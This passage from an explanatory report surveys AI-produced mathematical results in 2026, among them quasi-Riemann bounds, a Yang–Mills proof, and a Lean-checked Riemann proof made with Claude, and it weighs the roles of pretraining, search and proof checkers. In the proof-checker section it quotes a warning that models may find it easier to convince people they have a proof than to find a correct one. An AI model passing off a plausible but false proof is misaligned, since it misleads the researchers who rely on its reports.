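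One of the most important manuscripts concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the claim that all non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part ½. These zeros govern how prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and a second manuscript gave a still weaker limit of 11/12. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had worked through the proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose techniques the proof uses, said he believed the 11/12 version was correct. OpenAI had departed from its standard procedure for this work, and people had edited that version to make it easier to read.

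On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another Millennium problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics is mathematically sound. It withheld the 1,147-page proof until a committee of physicists it had appointed could examine it. The committee previewed its findings on 9 November and later released the proof, affirming the result. HeadTopics' *OpenAI’s ‘shepherds’ affirm blockbuster physics result* notes, however, that the committee's members admit they do not yet understand the proof in depth. The other part of the problem, the mass gap, remains unsolved.

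On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* reports that two independent organisations, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, examined the proof and are fully confident that it is correct. A proof of the full hypothesis also establishes the 7/8 and 11/12 limits, but it does not show that OpenAI's arguments for them are valid.

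This is the clearest case of a result that had long eluded experts, but Claude did not reach it alone. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a letter in which Alpöge says he set the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied steps that astonished him. The argument builds on Stepanov's proof of a similar statement about other number systems. Terence Tao said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If specialists find either in the 17 million lines, they will still have to work out how much of it came from Claude.

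### Which part of the system did the work

None of the 2026 results came from a base model, so they don't show what next-token prediction can do alone. Pretraining evidently supplies much of the knowledge. The model's chain of thought for the unit distance proof suggests that it had learned the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Bloom attributes the success of such systems to their patience and their familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

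The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to isolate. In the Erdős test, all five models had the same software and budget, and only Astra succeeded, so the difference must lie in the models. But Astra may differ from the others in its pretraining as well as its later training. OpenAI says only that the Navier–Stokes model's training began on 28 August and was still going on, without separating pretraining from later training.

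*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system in which many agents work on one problem, provides better evidence about search. It ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, on the unit distance problem with no internet access. Over 15 rounds, it passed partial results and failed attempts from each round to the next, and it produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction as OpenAI's proof. This suggests that organised search can make up for much of a model's weakness. However, the developers ran it after OpenAI's announcement, so they knew that a counterexample existed.

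Proof checkers can reward correct proofs during training, and during a search they let a system discard wrong ones without asking a person. In Astra's main run on the Erdős problems, the other 66 attempts reached the spending limit without producing a proof that passed the checker. Without a checker, some of them might have ended in a plausible but false proof. Wood warns that it will often be easier for models to convince people that they have a proof than to find a correct one.

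### Science without a proof checker

There is less evidence from outside mathematics. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the *New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, a key part of the discovery may have come from what users told Claude, which a search of published papers would not find.

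In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out whole research projects. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two projects are too few to establish a limit, but unlike the Erdős problems, they required the agents to decide which experiments would answer the question, with no program to check whether they had chosen well.
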